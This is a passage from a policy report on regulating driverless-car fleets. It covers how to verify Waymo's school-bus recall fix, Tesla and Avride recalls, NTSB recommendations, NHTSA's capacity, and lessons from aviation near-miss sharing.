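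A license covers one person, though. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet drives as much as about 16,000 people who each drive 13,000 miles a year. If each of those people committed one serious violation every ten years, an equally careful fleet would commit 1,600 a year. A limit designed for one driver would stop the fleet within a day or two. Dividing the points by mileage would prevent that, but a large fleet could then repeat one dangerous mistake hundreds of times without reaching the limit.

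A workable system would need to count repeats of the same failure separately from the overall rate of violations. It could count scattered mistakes per million miles. But a failure that recurs after the company has declared it fixed should count heavily no matter how far the fleet has driven, because it is evidence that the company misunderstood the cause. If the rule had been to take the fleet off freeways at the second entry into a closed freeway lane after the June fix, Waymo's cars would have reached that limit by November 6 at the latest, and the three events of November 9 would not have happened.

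A points system also needs an agreed list of violations and a way to measure them. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and performance tests for driverless cars, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Koopman had argued for such federal standards, partly because they would give NHTSA a clearer basis for ordering recalls. The standards could also set the tests a company's cars must pass before they return to the road.

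One objection to automatic stops is that they could increase deaths. A reader of Koopman's article asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they cause many fewer deaths overall. If they do, keeping the fleet running may well be better than stopping all of it, as in the case above where the fleet is otherwise 80% safer. But most triggers don't need to stop the whole fleet. California's freeway ban removed the dangerous situation and let surface-street service continue. A trigger could start with the narrowest exclusion the company can enforce and widen it if the failures continue.

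The objection about reporting is harder to answer. Published crash counts already give companies a reason to search less thoroughly for their own failures, and points would strengthen it. A regulator could give few or no points for a new failure that the company reports promptly, and many for one that it hid or that outsiders found first. Companies would still be reluctant to report a failure that recurs after a supposed fix, which is the kind of event that matters most. The regulator needs to learn of those events from sources the company doesn't control, such as cameras on school buses, reports from road crews and police notices.

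## Fixing the whole fleet and checking that the fix works

Before a restricted fleet returns to full service, the company has to show that its fix works, which usually takes much longer than changing the software. A company that owns its cars can update them all within days, but it then has to wait until the dangerous situation has occurred often enough to show whether the update worked.

### From one failure to a fleet-wide update

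The work has seven steps:

1. Define the failure class, the set of events that the fix should prevent.
2. Search the fleet's logs for other cases.
3. Choose a remedy, and limit the fleet's driving until it is ready if the risk is high enough.
4. Test the remedy on the known cases, and look for new faults.
5. Release it to a few cars first and then to the rest.
6. File the recall.
7. Monitor the fleet until there is enough evidence that the remedy works.

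The failure class should describe what the cars did, regardless of cause. NHTSA's December 2025 questions to Waymo covered any car that passed a school bus while the bus was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or just finishing. Waymo's recall covered only cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved off too early because of one software fault. Engineers need the narrow definition to write the repair and the broad one to notice cars that pass buses for other reasons.

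A class of failures can also be too broad. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). That crash raises questions about hidden pedestrians and speed near schools, so it needs a separate inquiry.

If engineers search the logs only for times the software recognized a stopped bus, they will miss the buses it failed to recognize. They also need records that don't depend on the software, such as video from cameras on the buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for three years of incidents and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The number of encounters is needed to calculate the rate of violations.

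Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in October 2025 while studying a rise in school-bus violations. The fix prioritized staying stopped over getting out of the bus's way. If it makes the cars too reluctant to move, they may block city buses, which the original feature was supposed to prevent. Engineers can check for this by replaying recorded encounters through the new software, although the other vehicles in a recording don't react to what the car now does.

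Some tests need the real equipment. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports that Austin's school transportation director offered Waymo parking-lot tests in early December. Waymo later said it had collected data with the district on various patterns of bus lights. The update was already on every car by December, and such tests would have been more useful before the release.

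Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if it introduces a common new fault, but a small first stage can't show that a rare fault is gone. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars encounters 3,000 stopped buses a week. An update on 1% of the cars gets about 30 encounters in its first week. That might be enough to show that the cars now freeze behind every parked bus, but it's far too few to show whether the update fixed a violation that happens once in 500 encounters. Meanwhile, the other 99% of the cars still have the known fault.

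In the recall report, the manufacturer states how many vehicles have the defect, what causes it, how the company found it and how it will fix it. Waymo had no owners to notify, because it owned all the cars. A company can file before it has a final remedy, as Waymo did after the flooded-road incident. NHTSA acknowledged the temporary limits on driving and required Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

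### How the school-bus case unfolded

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | A Waymo drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and video of it later reaches the news |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent software fix |
| November 5 | The update starts going out, and Waymo reassures the Austin school district |
| November 17 | All 3,067 affected cars have the update |
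| November 20 | Austin counts 19 violations and demands a pause during school-bus hours |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 5 | Waymo announces the recall and declines to pause |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more buses in Austin |
| January 23 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| March 25 | A Waymo passes another Austin bus |
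| November 6 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix worked |

The November update may not have fixed the fault behind the Atlanta incident. The car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway and the car could not detect its signals, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. If so, this was a detection failure, whereas the main fault in the recall was a bad decision about a bus the car had detected. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA dates the first known case of that fault to the same day, but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and that Waymo found through its own monitoring. The update also included other improvements for school buses,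 which may have helped in cases like Atlanta's.

In a November 20 letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place, and the lawyers concluded that the updates were not working.

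The five violations are weaker evidence that the update failed than they seem, because some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The rollout began on November 5, and the last cars did not get the update until November 17. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the latest from November 14, which fits that explanation. The software version in each car at the time of its violation would show whether it is right. But if Waymo did tell the district that the updates were in place, it did so too early.

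Austin demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had paused or would pause, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but declined to suspend service, saying that its recent software fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

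That was a weak reason, since Waymo had little evidence yet that the fixes worked. A better one was the harm that human drivers would have caused in place of its cars. Austin had just over 100 Waymos. If each drove 1,000 miles a week, with a quarter of those miles during the hours in question, a pause over ten weeks of school would have moved 250,000 miles to human drivers. At the rates in Waymo's five-city comparison, human drivers would have had about 0.05 more crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance than Waymo's cars. At the district's pace of 1.5 violations a week, the pause would have prevented about 15. It would have reduced serious injuries only if more than about one violation in 300 seriously injured someone.

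Nobody has measured that risk. The calculation also leaves out the special duty drivers have toward children getting off a bus, and it assumes that human drivers would have replaced every mile. It is still a reasonable argument against stopping the whole service for eight hours a day, but not against Koopman's suggestion of keeping cars away from buses.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

On January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo queried a remote adviser in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed the bus, the adviser replied "No", and the Waymo drove on, followed by the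 car behind it.

Shepardson wrote that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Whether the cars prompted it matters for the repair, because software that becomes less certain of a stop signal when other drivers ignore it will fail most often where drivers ignore stop signals most.

According to the NTSB, the car stayed where it was until a human gave it the wrong answer, so the violation would have happened even if the November fix worked perfectly.

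Better perception might have made the question unnecessary on this occasion, but no perception system is certain every time. Whenever a car needs help, one mistaken "No" could send it past the bus. Suppose the fleet encounters 3,000 stopped buses a week, the cars ask for help in 2% of encounters, and advisers wrongly release them in 1% of those requests. That gives 0.6 violations a week, or about 22 in a 36-week school year, even if the software handles the other 98% of encounters without a mistake.

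The right remedy depends on why the adviser was wrong. If the adviser had a poor or delayed view of the bus, Waymo could improve the video. If the adviser misunderstood "active signals", it could improve the wording, and if the adviser answered too fast, it could improve the training or workload. Waymo could also change the rule so that an adviser can keep a car stopped but cannot release it while its cameras show flashing red lights. A second adviser would help if the first had been careless, but both could make the same mistake if they saw the same poor video.

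NHTSA's first question to Waymo on December 3, before the January incident, was about the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed despite a stopped bus. A fleet-wide test of the November update should therefore have included the advisers, for example by sending them recorded scenes with known answers during normal shifts and counting their mistakes.

### How many clean encounters are enough

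The rule of three applies to bus encounters as it does to miles, if the encounters are independent. A fleet needs about 1,500 encounters without a violation to rule out a rate of one violation per 500 encounters with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out one per 10,000.

Waymo has claimed that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). The table assumes 3,000 encounters a week for the whole fleet and 100 for Austin, which had roughly one-thirtieth of the cars.

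| Violation rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Whole fleet | Austin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | Half a week | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 weeks | 300 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 weeks | 3,000 weeks |

These are weeks of school, so holidays don't count. Waymo finished its update the week before Thanksgiving and filed the recall on December 10. In between, the fleet would have had about two and a half weeks of school and 7,500 encounters. Even if none of them had ended in a failure, that would only have ruled out failure rates above one in 2,500 encounters.

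A regulator also has to choose the target rate. At one violation per 10,000 encounters, this fleet would still pass about 11 buses illegally in a school year. No amount of driving could satisfy Austin's demand for a guarantee of no violations.

Several things increase the number of encounters needed. If the company detects only half of its violations, it needs twice as many encounters. If the fault can appear only in unusual encounters, such as when a car approaches from a side street, only those encounters count toward the total. If there is one violation during the trial, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 encounters instead of 30,000.

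Restarting the count after a violation makes sense only if the company has found the cause and changed something that should prevent it from happening again. If the fleet's true rate is exactly one violation in 10,000 encounters and the company changes nothing, it will still eventually get a clean run of 30,000, after about 190,000 encounters and 19 violations on average.

The software also keeps changing during the wait. The August 2025 release caused the school-bus fault by changing how cars predicted other road users' behavior, although the feature for making way for buses predated that release. Encounters under one release are good evidence about the next only if engineers have confirmed by testing that the relevant behavior stayed the same.

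### The record after the update

Violations in Austin continued at first. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January, five more than in its November letter. With roughly five weeks of school in between, the pace had dropped from 1.5 a week to about one. That is poor evidence of improvement, because the old pace would have produced five or fewer about one time in four.

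Koopman wrote early in 2026 that Waymo seemed to have had two failed fixes. He may have counted the December recall as one of them, but that recall was the formal record of the November update and included no new software.

Violations seem to have become much less frequent after mid-January. School Transportation News later counted 25 in Austin, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that the NTSB had added the March 25 incident to its investigation. If there were no others, there were about two violations in ten weeks of school, compared with the 15 expected at the old pace. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the drop. But it came two months after the update, so later changes probably explain much of it.

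In November, Waymo said it had received no citations since March. If that is right, and Austin has kept recording and citing violations as before, the city has gone about 21 weeks of school without a violation. By the rule of three, the rate there is then below one violation every seven weeks, at least 90% lower than in fall 2025. The lack of citations is much weaker evidence elsewhere. Koopman pointed out that Austin caught the violations because its buses have enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta someone had to see the car.

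On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether the recall remedy was adequate. The agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin in its summary but withholds the total as confidential.

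Most of the violations that Austin counted came before the update, so NHTSA is probably counting many incidents from elsewhere, perhaps from Waymo's own logs. Some of these may be less clear-cut, since the agency's definition includes passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm.

The update may have reduced violations even if most of the incidents came after it. Cars had the faulty release for about nine weeks, from its broad deployment in mid-September until November 17. If NHTSA's count runs to the end of the school year, it includes about 24 weeks of school after the update. If the number of encounters each week stayed the same, the violation rate could then have fallen by about 60% with as many incidents after the update as before. If the count ends in January, it includes fewer weeks of school after the update than before, and a majority of incidents after it would mean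 that the weekly number rose. Publishing the monthly totals would show which of these happened.

The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall. The NTSB was also still investigating in November, and its final report will come out between January 2027 and January 2028 if Koopman's estimate of 12 to 24 months is right.

### Were the cars worse than human drivers?

In a self-described back-of-the-envelope analysis, Koopman estimated that Waymo's school-bus violation record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A cruder comparison in School Transportation News gives a bigger gap. One in 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin had illegally passed a stopped bus, while Waymo had about one violation for every four cars, or 65 times as many per vehicle.

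But robotaxis drive much more than private cars. At 1,000 miles a week, a Waymo covers about four times the distance of a typical driver, which reduces the gap from 65 times to about 16 times. Many of the area's 2.1 million vehicles also seldom drive where the district's buses run, so the gap for the same exposure is probably smaller. Waymos that work through the night encounter fewer buses per mile, which raises the estimate. Ten times worse is plausible for Austin in the fall of 2025, but the true figure could easily be five or twenty times.

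Waymo told a local television station that it was invested in showing performance around school buses that exceeds that of human-driven vehicles (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objected that investing in good performance is different from achieving it. Waymo also cited its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, which doesn't measure whether its cars stop for buses. Education Week reported that by January Waymo was claiming directly that its cars did better than humans around school buses.

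The answer depends heavily on the number of encounters. If Austin's 1.5 violations a week were the only ones in 3,000 weekly encounters nationwide, the national rate would be one in 2,000. If Austin's cars had only 100 encounters a week, the rate there would be one in 67. The national figure looks much better partly because most cities have no reliable way to catch violations. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing encounters and violations for each city, along with human drivers' violation rate per encounter, measured by the same bus cameras.

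Waymo's more recent record is better. If Koopman is right that 1.5 violations a week was ten times the human rate, human drivers with the same exposure would have committed about three in the 21 weeks of school since March. Waymo's cars had none, which is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that in Austin they are now no worse than human drivers at stopping for buses. That conclusion is far from settled, because it depends on Waymo's own statement about citations and on Koopman's rough estimate.

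### Tesla's and Avride's recalls

Verifying a fix is much harder when customers own the cars and have to supervise them, as Tesla's Autopilot recall shows. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its older Level 2 system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. An over-the-air update added more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, citing crashes in cars that already had the update and the results of its own tests. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

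Waymo can confirm that a remedy is active in every car, but investigators could not tell from Tesla's installation figures how many drivers had kept all of the new safeguards on. Even with the safeguards on, the remedy would work only if drivers paid more attention. To test whether they did, investigators would need to compare how often drivers looked away for too long, per hour of Autopilot use, before and after the update. Crashes in updated cars are a reason to investigate, but investigators can't tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing the hours of use.

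In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a self-driving company that works with Uber, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record reports that Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August because its software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or leaving enough room. All of them were due to have the new software by August 31, 11 days after the recall filing.

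Avride's small fleet is easy to update, but testing a fix takes a long time. To show that a type of crash happens less than once per million miles, the fleet has to drive 3 million miles without that type of crash. At 1,000 miles per car each week, Avride would need about 13 weeks, while Waymo's fleet covers that distance in five days. Avride has said its incidents have steadily declined relative to mileage, but an overall decline doesn't show that this particular fault is gone.

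NHTSA should also check the scope of Avride's fix. Its concerns included cars that failed to slow for stopped vehicles and cars that hit stationary objects partly blocking their lane. The recall describes lane changes, merging and veering, which does not clearly cover either problem. Before closing the investigation, NHTSA should match each of the 16 crashes to a software change or ask for a further remedy.

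### When to close a recall

A regulator could reasonably close a software recall once all of these are true:

- Every affected car has the remedy, including cars that were in storage or under repair during the rollout.
- The company has explained each incident since the update and fixed any cause that the update missed.
- The fleet has completed a number of clean encounters that the regulator set in advance, in the conditions where the failures happened.
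- Someone outside the company has checked a sample of recordings for violations that its own search missed.
- The remedy has not created a new hazard, such as cars that block traffic.
- Every later software release has to pass the same tests.

The required number of encounters should depend on how bad the failure could be. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 500 or higher may be enough when the failure is stopping too long behind a bus. If the car drives past children, a regulator might require the company to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 or higher, and to keep its cars away from stopped buses until it has done so. Engineers can gather some of that evidence faster by staging encounters on a closed course, but these tests can cover only situations that somebody thought of.

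If the fleet rarely encounters the dangerous situation, the regulator may have to decide before the fleet can reach the target. It could then close the recall based on an engineering explanation and staged tests, on condition that the company reports any recurrence within days. That is reasonable when the cause is simple and engineers can reproduce it, but not when each new incident has a different cause.

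By these criteria, Waymo's school-bus recall should stay open. The company has updated every car, and its record in Austin since March is encouraging. But the NTSB has not yet determined why the remote adviser gave the wrong answer, and the number of encounters is still unpublished. NHTSA can ask for the number of encounters and violations by city, month and software release, and could publish enough of this data for a school district to judge whether the buses on its streets are safer.

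## Making companies and regulators act on the findings

Waymo could fix its school-bus fault without anyone else's agreement. But many investigations call for changes that only another company or agency can make, and the NTSB can't force it to make them. Two fatal Tesla crashes in Florida, almost three years apart, show how a finding can go unused.

### Two Teslas and two crossing trucks

Both drivers had switched on Autopilot on a highway that trucks could cross, and both died when their cars drove under the side of a trailer.

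| | Williston, May 7, 2016 | Delray Beach, March 1, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | Turning left across the highway | Pulling out of a private driveway |
| Car's speed | 74 mph in a 65 mph zone | 69 mph in a 55 mph zone |
| Autopilot | On for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip | On for the last 10 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes | Not detected in the last 8 seconds |
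| Evasive action | None | None |

The NTSB reached nearly the same conclusion in two crash investigations, that the truck driver failed to yield and the Tesla driver relied too much on the automation. Tesla had not designed its emergency braking to react to traffic crossing the car's path. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering on limited-access highways, where trucks don't cross, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere.

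In September 2017, after the Williston investigation, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to make their systems work only in the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41), and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver was paying attention (H-17-42). It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had built in the limits on operating conditions (H-17-38). Five of the six manufacturers replied, but in February 2020 the NTSB's chairman said the board was still waiting for Tesla's response.

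Tesla's one relevant change by then was to shorten the time a driver could keep both hands off the wheel before the car gave a warning. That was of little use in Delray Beach, where Autopilot had been on for only ten seconds. If Tesla had followed H-17-41, Autopilot would not have been available on that road. The driver might still have hit the truck, but he would have been steering, which would have given him a strong reason to look ahead.

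The NTSB found that Tesla's failure to restrict the system and NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method both contributed to the second crash. NHTSA had closed its own inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect.

Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023, which added alerts and checks on drivers, came more than six years after H-17-42. It followed a defect investigation by NHTSA, which could have tried to force a recall. Other manufacturers' driver monitoring also still has gaps. In its March 2026 report on the two Ford crashes, the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer for Ford's distraction alert, so a driver could repeatedly look away without a warning.

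### How the NTSB tracks its recommendations

Each NTSB recommendation has a number, a named recipient and a specific action. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the NTSB (2019) wrote separately to NHTSA, the state of Arizona, Uber's self-driving unit and the association of state motor vehicle administrators. It asked each of them to reply within 90 days and describe what they had done or intended to do.

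Federal law requires the Transportation Secretary to answer within that time and to give reasons for any refusal. Companies and states have no such duty, so Tesla broke no law by not answering.

The NTSB then grades the response. While a recommendation is open, the grade is acceptable or unacceptable depending on whether the recipient is making progress. The board closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient has done what the board asked or found a good alternative. It uses "Closed—Unacceptable Action" when it no longer expects the recipient to act, even though the hazard may remain. It closed the data-recording recommendations this way in March 2026.

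By the NTSB's own count, recipients have acted on roughly four in five of its recommendations across all kinds of transport. The record is worse for automated driving. Koopman pointed to a 2021 list of six recommendations, going back to 2015, on which the NTSB had rated the response of NHTSA or the Transportation Department unacceptable. He rightly argues that the recommendations are still valuable because they document what the industry should be doing and let outsiders see who has refused. A plaintiff's lawyer or a state legislator can use such a record. But it took a regulator with legal powers to get Tesla to recall its cars.

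### The safety assessments that NHTSA never required

The NTSB addressed two of its Tempe recommendations to NHTSA. In H-19-47, it asked NHTSA to require every company testing an automated driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. In H-19-48, it asked NHTSA to evaluate those assessments continuously and decide whether each company had appropriate safeguards, including a way to monitor any human operator.

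NHTSA has carried out neither recommendation in the seven years since the NTSB made them, and both were on the 2021 list of unacceptable responses. Its 2017 guidance invited companies to publish voluntary self-assessments. According to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), the Transportation Department's new national strategy creates no binding obligations, and the guidance that will replace the 2017 document will also be voluntary. The new guidance should at least cover remote operations, software updates and safety management. NHTSA also proposed a program to evaluate and oversee driverless fleets (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*), but participation would have been voluntary.

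NHTSA has explained its slow rulemaking mainly by the need for research, telling Congress that it may have to do complex technical studies before it has enough data to meet the legal requirements for a rule (NHTSA, 2024). A federal vehicle safety standard must be practicable and objective, and it is hard to write an objective test of whether a company's safety plan is good enough.

This defense is reasonable for H-19-48 but poor for H-19-47, because requiring a company to submit a document is not a vehicle standard. NHTSA has required crash reports by order since 2021, and its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) listed mandatory reporting and disclosure among the mechanisms the agency was considering.

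NHTSA also reviews some fleets before they carry paying passengers. In July 2026 it granted an exemption that lets Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency can set operating terms for such vehicles based on what the system can do now, and change them as the technology develops or problems arise. But Zoox needed the exemption because its vehicles don't meet standards written for human drivers, so a robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and meets those standards doesn't need one, even if its software is worse.

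Two developments in 2026 could revive the Tempe recommendations in another form. In June the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft required monitoring after deployment and a safety case from the manufacturer, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Under the underlying treaty, a country that votes for the regulation has to start considering it for its own law but doesn't have to adopt it. In Congress, a House committee passed a transportation bill with a safety-case requirement for automated trucks, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). The manufacturer would lead that process, so the bill is closer to H-19-47 than to H-19-48.

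### A smaller agency

Reviewing safety assessments takes expert staff, and NHTSA has lost many employees. *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, lists 554 active employees at the agency in January 2026, down 30% from a peak of 790 in 2024. The report qualifies the lower figure with "reportedly", but Burnett cites congressional data showing a similar drop, from 772 to 555, through financial incentives to leave.

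NHTSA told Shepardson (2025) that its staff had grown by 30% under President Biden, to about 800, which implies roughly 615 before the growth. The agency is now smaller than it was before that growth, while driverless fleets are far larger.

Claims Journal (2025) reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said his department had cut no safety-critical employees. The staff totals don't show whether he is right, because they include people who work on fuel economy and the national driver register. The number of investigators and software specialists in the defects office would be more informative.

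NHTSA was already issuing rules late before the staff cuts. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had issued six, all of them late. More money seems to have helped. NHTSA finished 37 rules in the three years to 2024 and partly credited extra funding from the 2021 infrastructure law. Cuts this large will probably slow it again, and it may have to choose between investigating fleets already on the road and writing standards for the next ones.

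### How aviation shares its near misses

In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood when they could descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to that crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person, send out alerts about urgent hazards and add the report to a public database. If someone reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine them or suspend their license for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

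Airlines also collect data from routine flights and search it for warning signs, such as approaches that are too fast. Since 2007 many of them have pooled this data through a program run by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, under rules that limit how the FAA can use it for punishment. An airline that sees three terrain warnings near one airport may attribute them to chance, but if ten airlines each see three there, the approach itself probably needs to change.

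The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997, brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. Its members study past accidents and pooled data, estimate how much risk each possible measure would remove, and agree on which ones to adopt. Many of these measures are voluntary, so members can adopt them without waiting for a rule.

The FAA reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team's work, along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight also fell, halving from one in 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. If the US risk would also have halved without the team, that still leaves a further reduction of about two-thirds to explain. But the periods don't match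 exactly, fatal crashes are rare enough to make the rate fluctuate, and better terrain-warning equipment was spreading at the same time. No group of comparable US airlines stayed out of the system long enough to serve as a control.

So the sharing probably helped, but nobody has measured how much. The best evidence is that the United crew's warning might well have saved 92 lives if it had reached TWA.

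Collecting reports isn't enough, however, because an agency can fail to act on its own warnings just as it can fail to act on the NTSB's. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that in just over three years before the crash, airliners and helicopters there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The FAA had the data but didn't move the helicopter route.

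### What would carry over to driverless fleets

Airlines fly the same few models of aircraft, so one airline's discovery about an aircraft often applies directly to another. Robotaxi companies write their own software, so Zoox would learn little from the line of code that made a Waymo drive past a school bus. But it could learn a lot from the situation, in which the bus was partly across a driveway and its signals were hidden from a car coming out of a side street. A shared description of the scenario would need to include the road layout, light, weather, how everyone moved, and what the car did wrong. Other companies could then simulate it to see whether their own cars make the same mistake.

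Small fleets would benefit most from sharing scenarios. If a situation that no company's software can handle comes up once per 20 million miles, as in the earlier example, Waymo would encounter it after five weeks on average. Avride's 223 cars, at 1,000 miles each a week, would take about 90 weeks, so sharing could give Avride more than a year's warning. Waymo would get much less in return and would reveal its cars' weaknesses to competitors. A purely voluntary scheme could therefore lose the company with the most to contribute, which is an argument for requiring companies to share at least the most serious scenarios.

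Common formats would make the exchange practical. SAE's *North American CAV Performance Data Standard* (2026) describes much of the data from connected and automated vehicles as fragmented, inconsistently formatted and hard to reuse. Companies could start with a common format for a short scenario file and convert their own data into it, which would be cheaper than changing how every car records.

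Protected reporting would also have to work differently than it does in aviation. A pilot's report is valuable because the pilot may be the only person who knows about the mistake, whereas a driverless car's operator usually has a recording. Immunity makes most sense for individuals whose knowledge isn't in the log, such as a remote adviser who answered "No" because the video froze, or an engineer who thinks a test was inadequate. A company should get less protection, because if it could avoid a recall by reporting a fault confidentially, the fault could go unfixed.

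Keeping reports anonymous is also harder than in aviation, because the US has many airlines but few robotaxi companies. Anyone reading about a driverless car in a flooded street could guess which company ran it. NASA could plausibly run such a system, as it does for aviation, but it would have to delay some reports or combine them before publication.

Companies have three main reasons to resist sharing:

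- Trade secrets are the easiest to protect, since a scenario can leave out the software, the sensor design and the reason for the failure. What it can't hide is that the failure happened, which is embarrassing but isn't a trade secret.
- Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In 1969 the Justice Department accused US carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. Sharing descriptions of hazards is much safer legally than agreeing on when to fix them. It would help to have a neutral organization hold the data and government staff attend the meetings.
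- Lawsuits are the hardest problem, because a near-miss report could become evidence that the company knew about a danger before somebody died. Congress has let the FAA keep voluntarily submitted safety information from the public, and NHTSA would probably need similar authority. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying recordings, or an injured person could lose evidence they would otherwise have had.

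Carmakers already share some safety data despite these concerns. In the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, competing manufacturers give MITRE data on which safety features each car has, and MITRE matches it with police crash reports. No single manufacturer could have produced the partnership's 2025 study, which covered about 98 million vehicles. It found that automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end collisions by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

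The partnership is good evidence that rivals will pool data through a trusted third party, but weaker evidence that they would share near misses. It publishes combined results that mostly make the technology look good, and companies would be much less willing to share a list of situations in which their cars drove toward construction workers.

### British inspectors and American driving tests

Britain and the United States are each adding an institution they lack. Britain has specialist investigators for air, rail and sea accidents but has had no permanent equivalent for roads. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can enter premises, take evidence and demand information after an incident involving an authorized automated vehicle. They aim to understand and reduce risks, and don't assign blame or liability.

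The Act also lets the government respond to findings by restricting, suspending or withdrawing a vehicle's authorization and fining the company responsible. Giving the authorities false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, can be a crime. This would matter in cases like Cruise's briefings in San Francisco.

The inspectors are less independent than the NTSB because the Transport Secretary both appoints them and is responsible for authorizing the vehicles. An inspector who concludes that the department approved a car too easily is criticizing the minister who appointed them. The inspectors also have no record to judge them by. In 2025 the government planned to allow small driverless pilots from spring 2026 and to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

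The United States already has an independent investigator, but it lacks a federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. In March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would write one. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in an interview republished by Claims Journal that the planned tests of driving skills have to be objective, so that a manufacturer can know with certainty whether its vehicle complies. For example, a test might put a car behind a stopped school bus while other cars pass the bus, as happened in Austin. A car that failed would violate a federal standard, and NHTSA could seek a recall without having to argue that the behavior was a defect.

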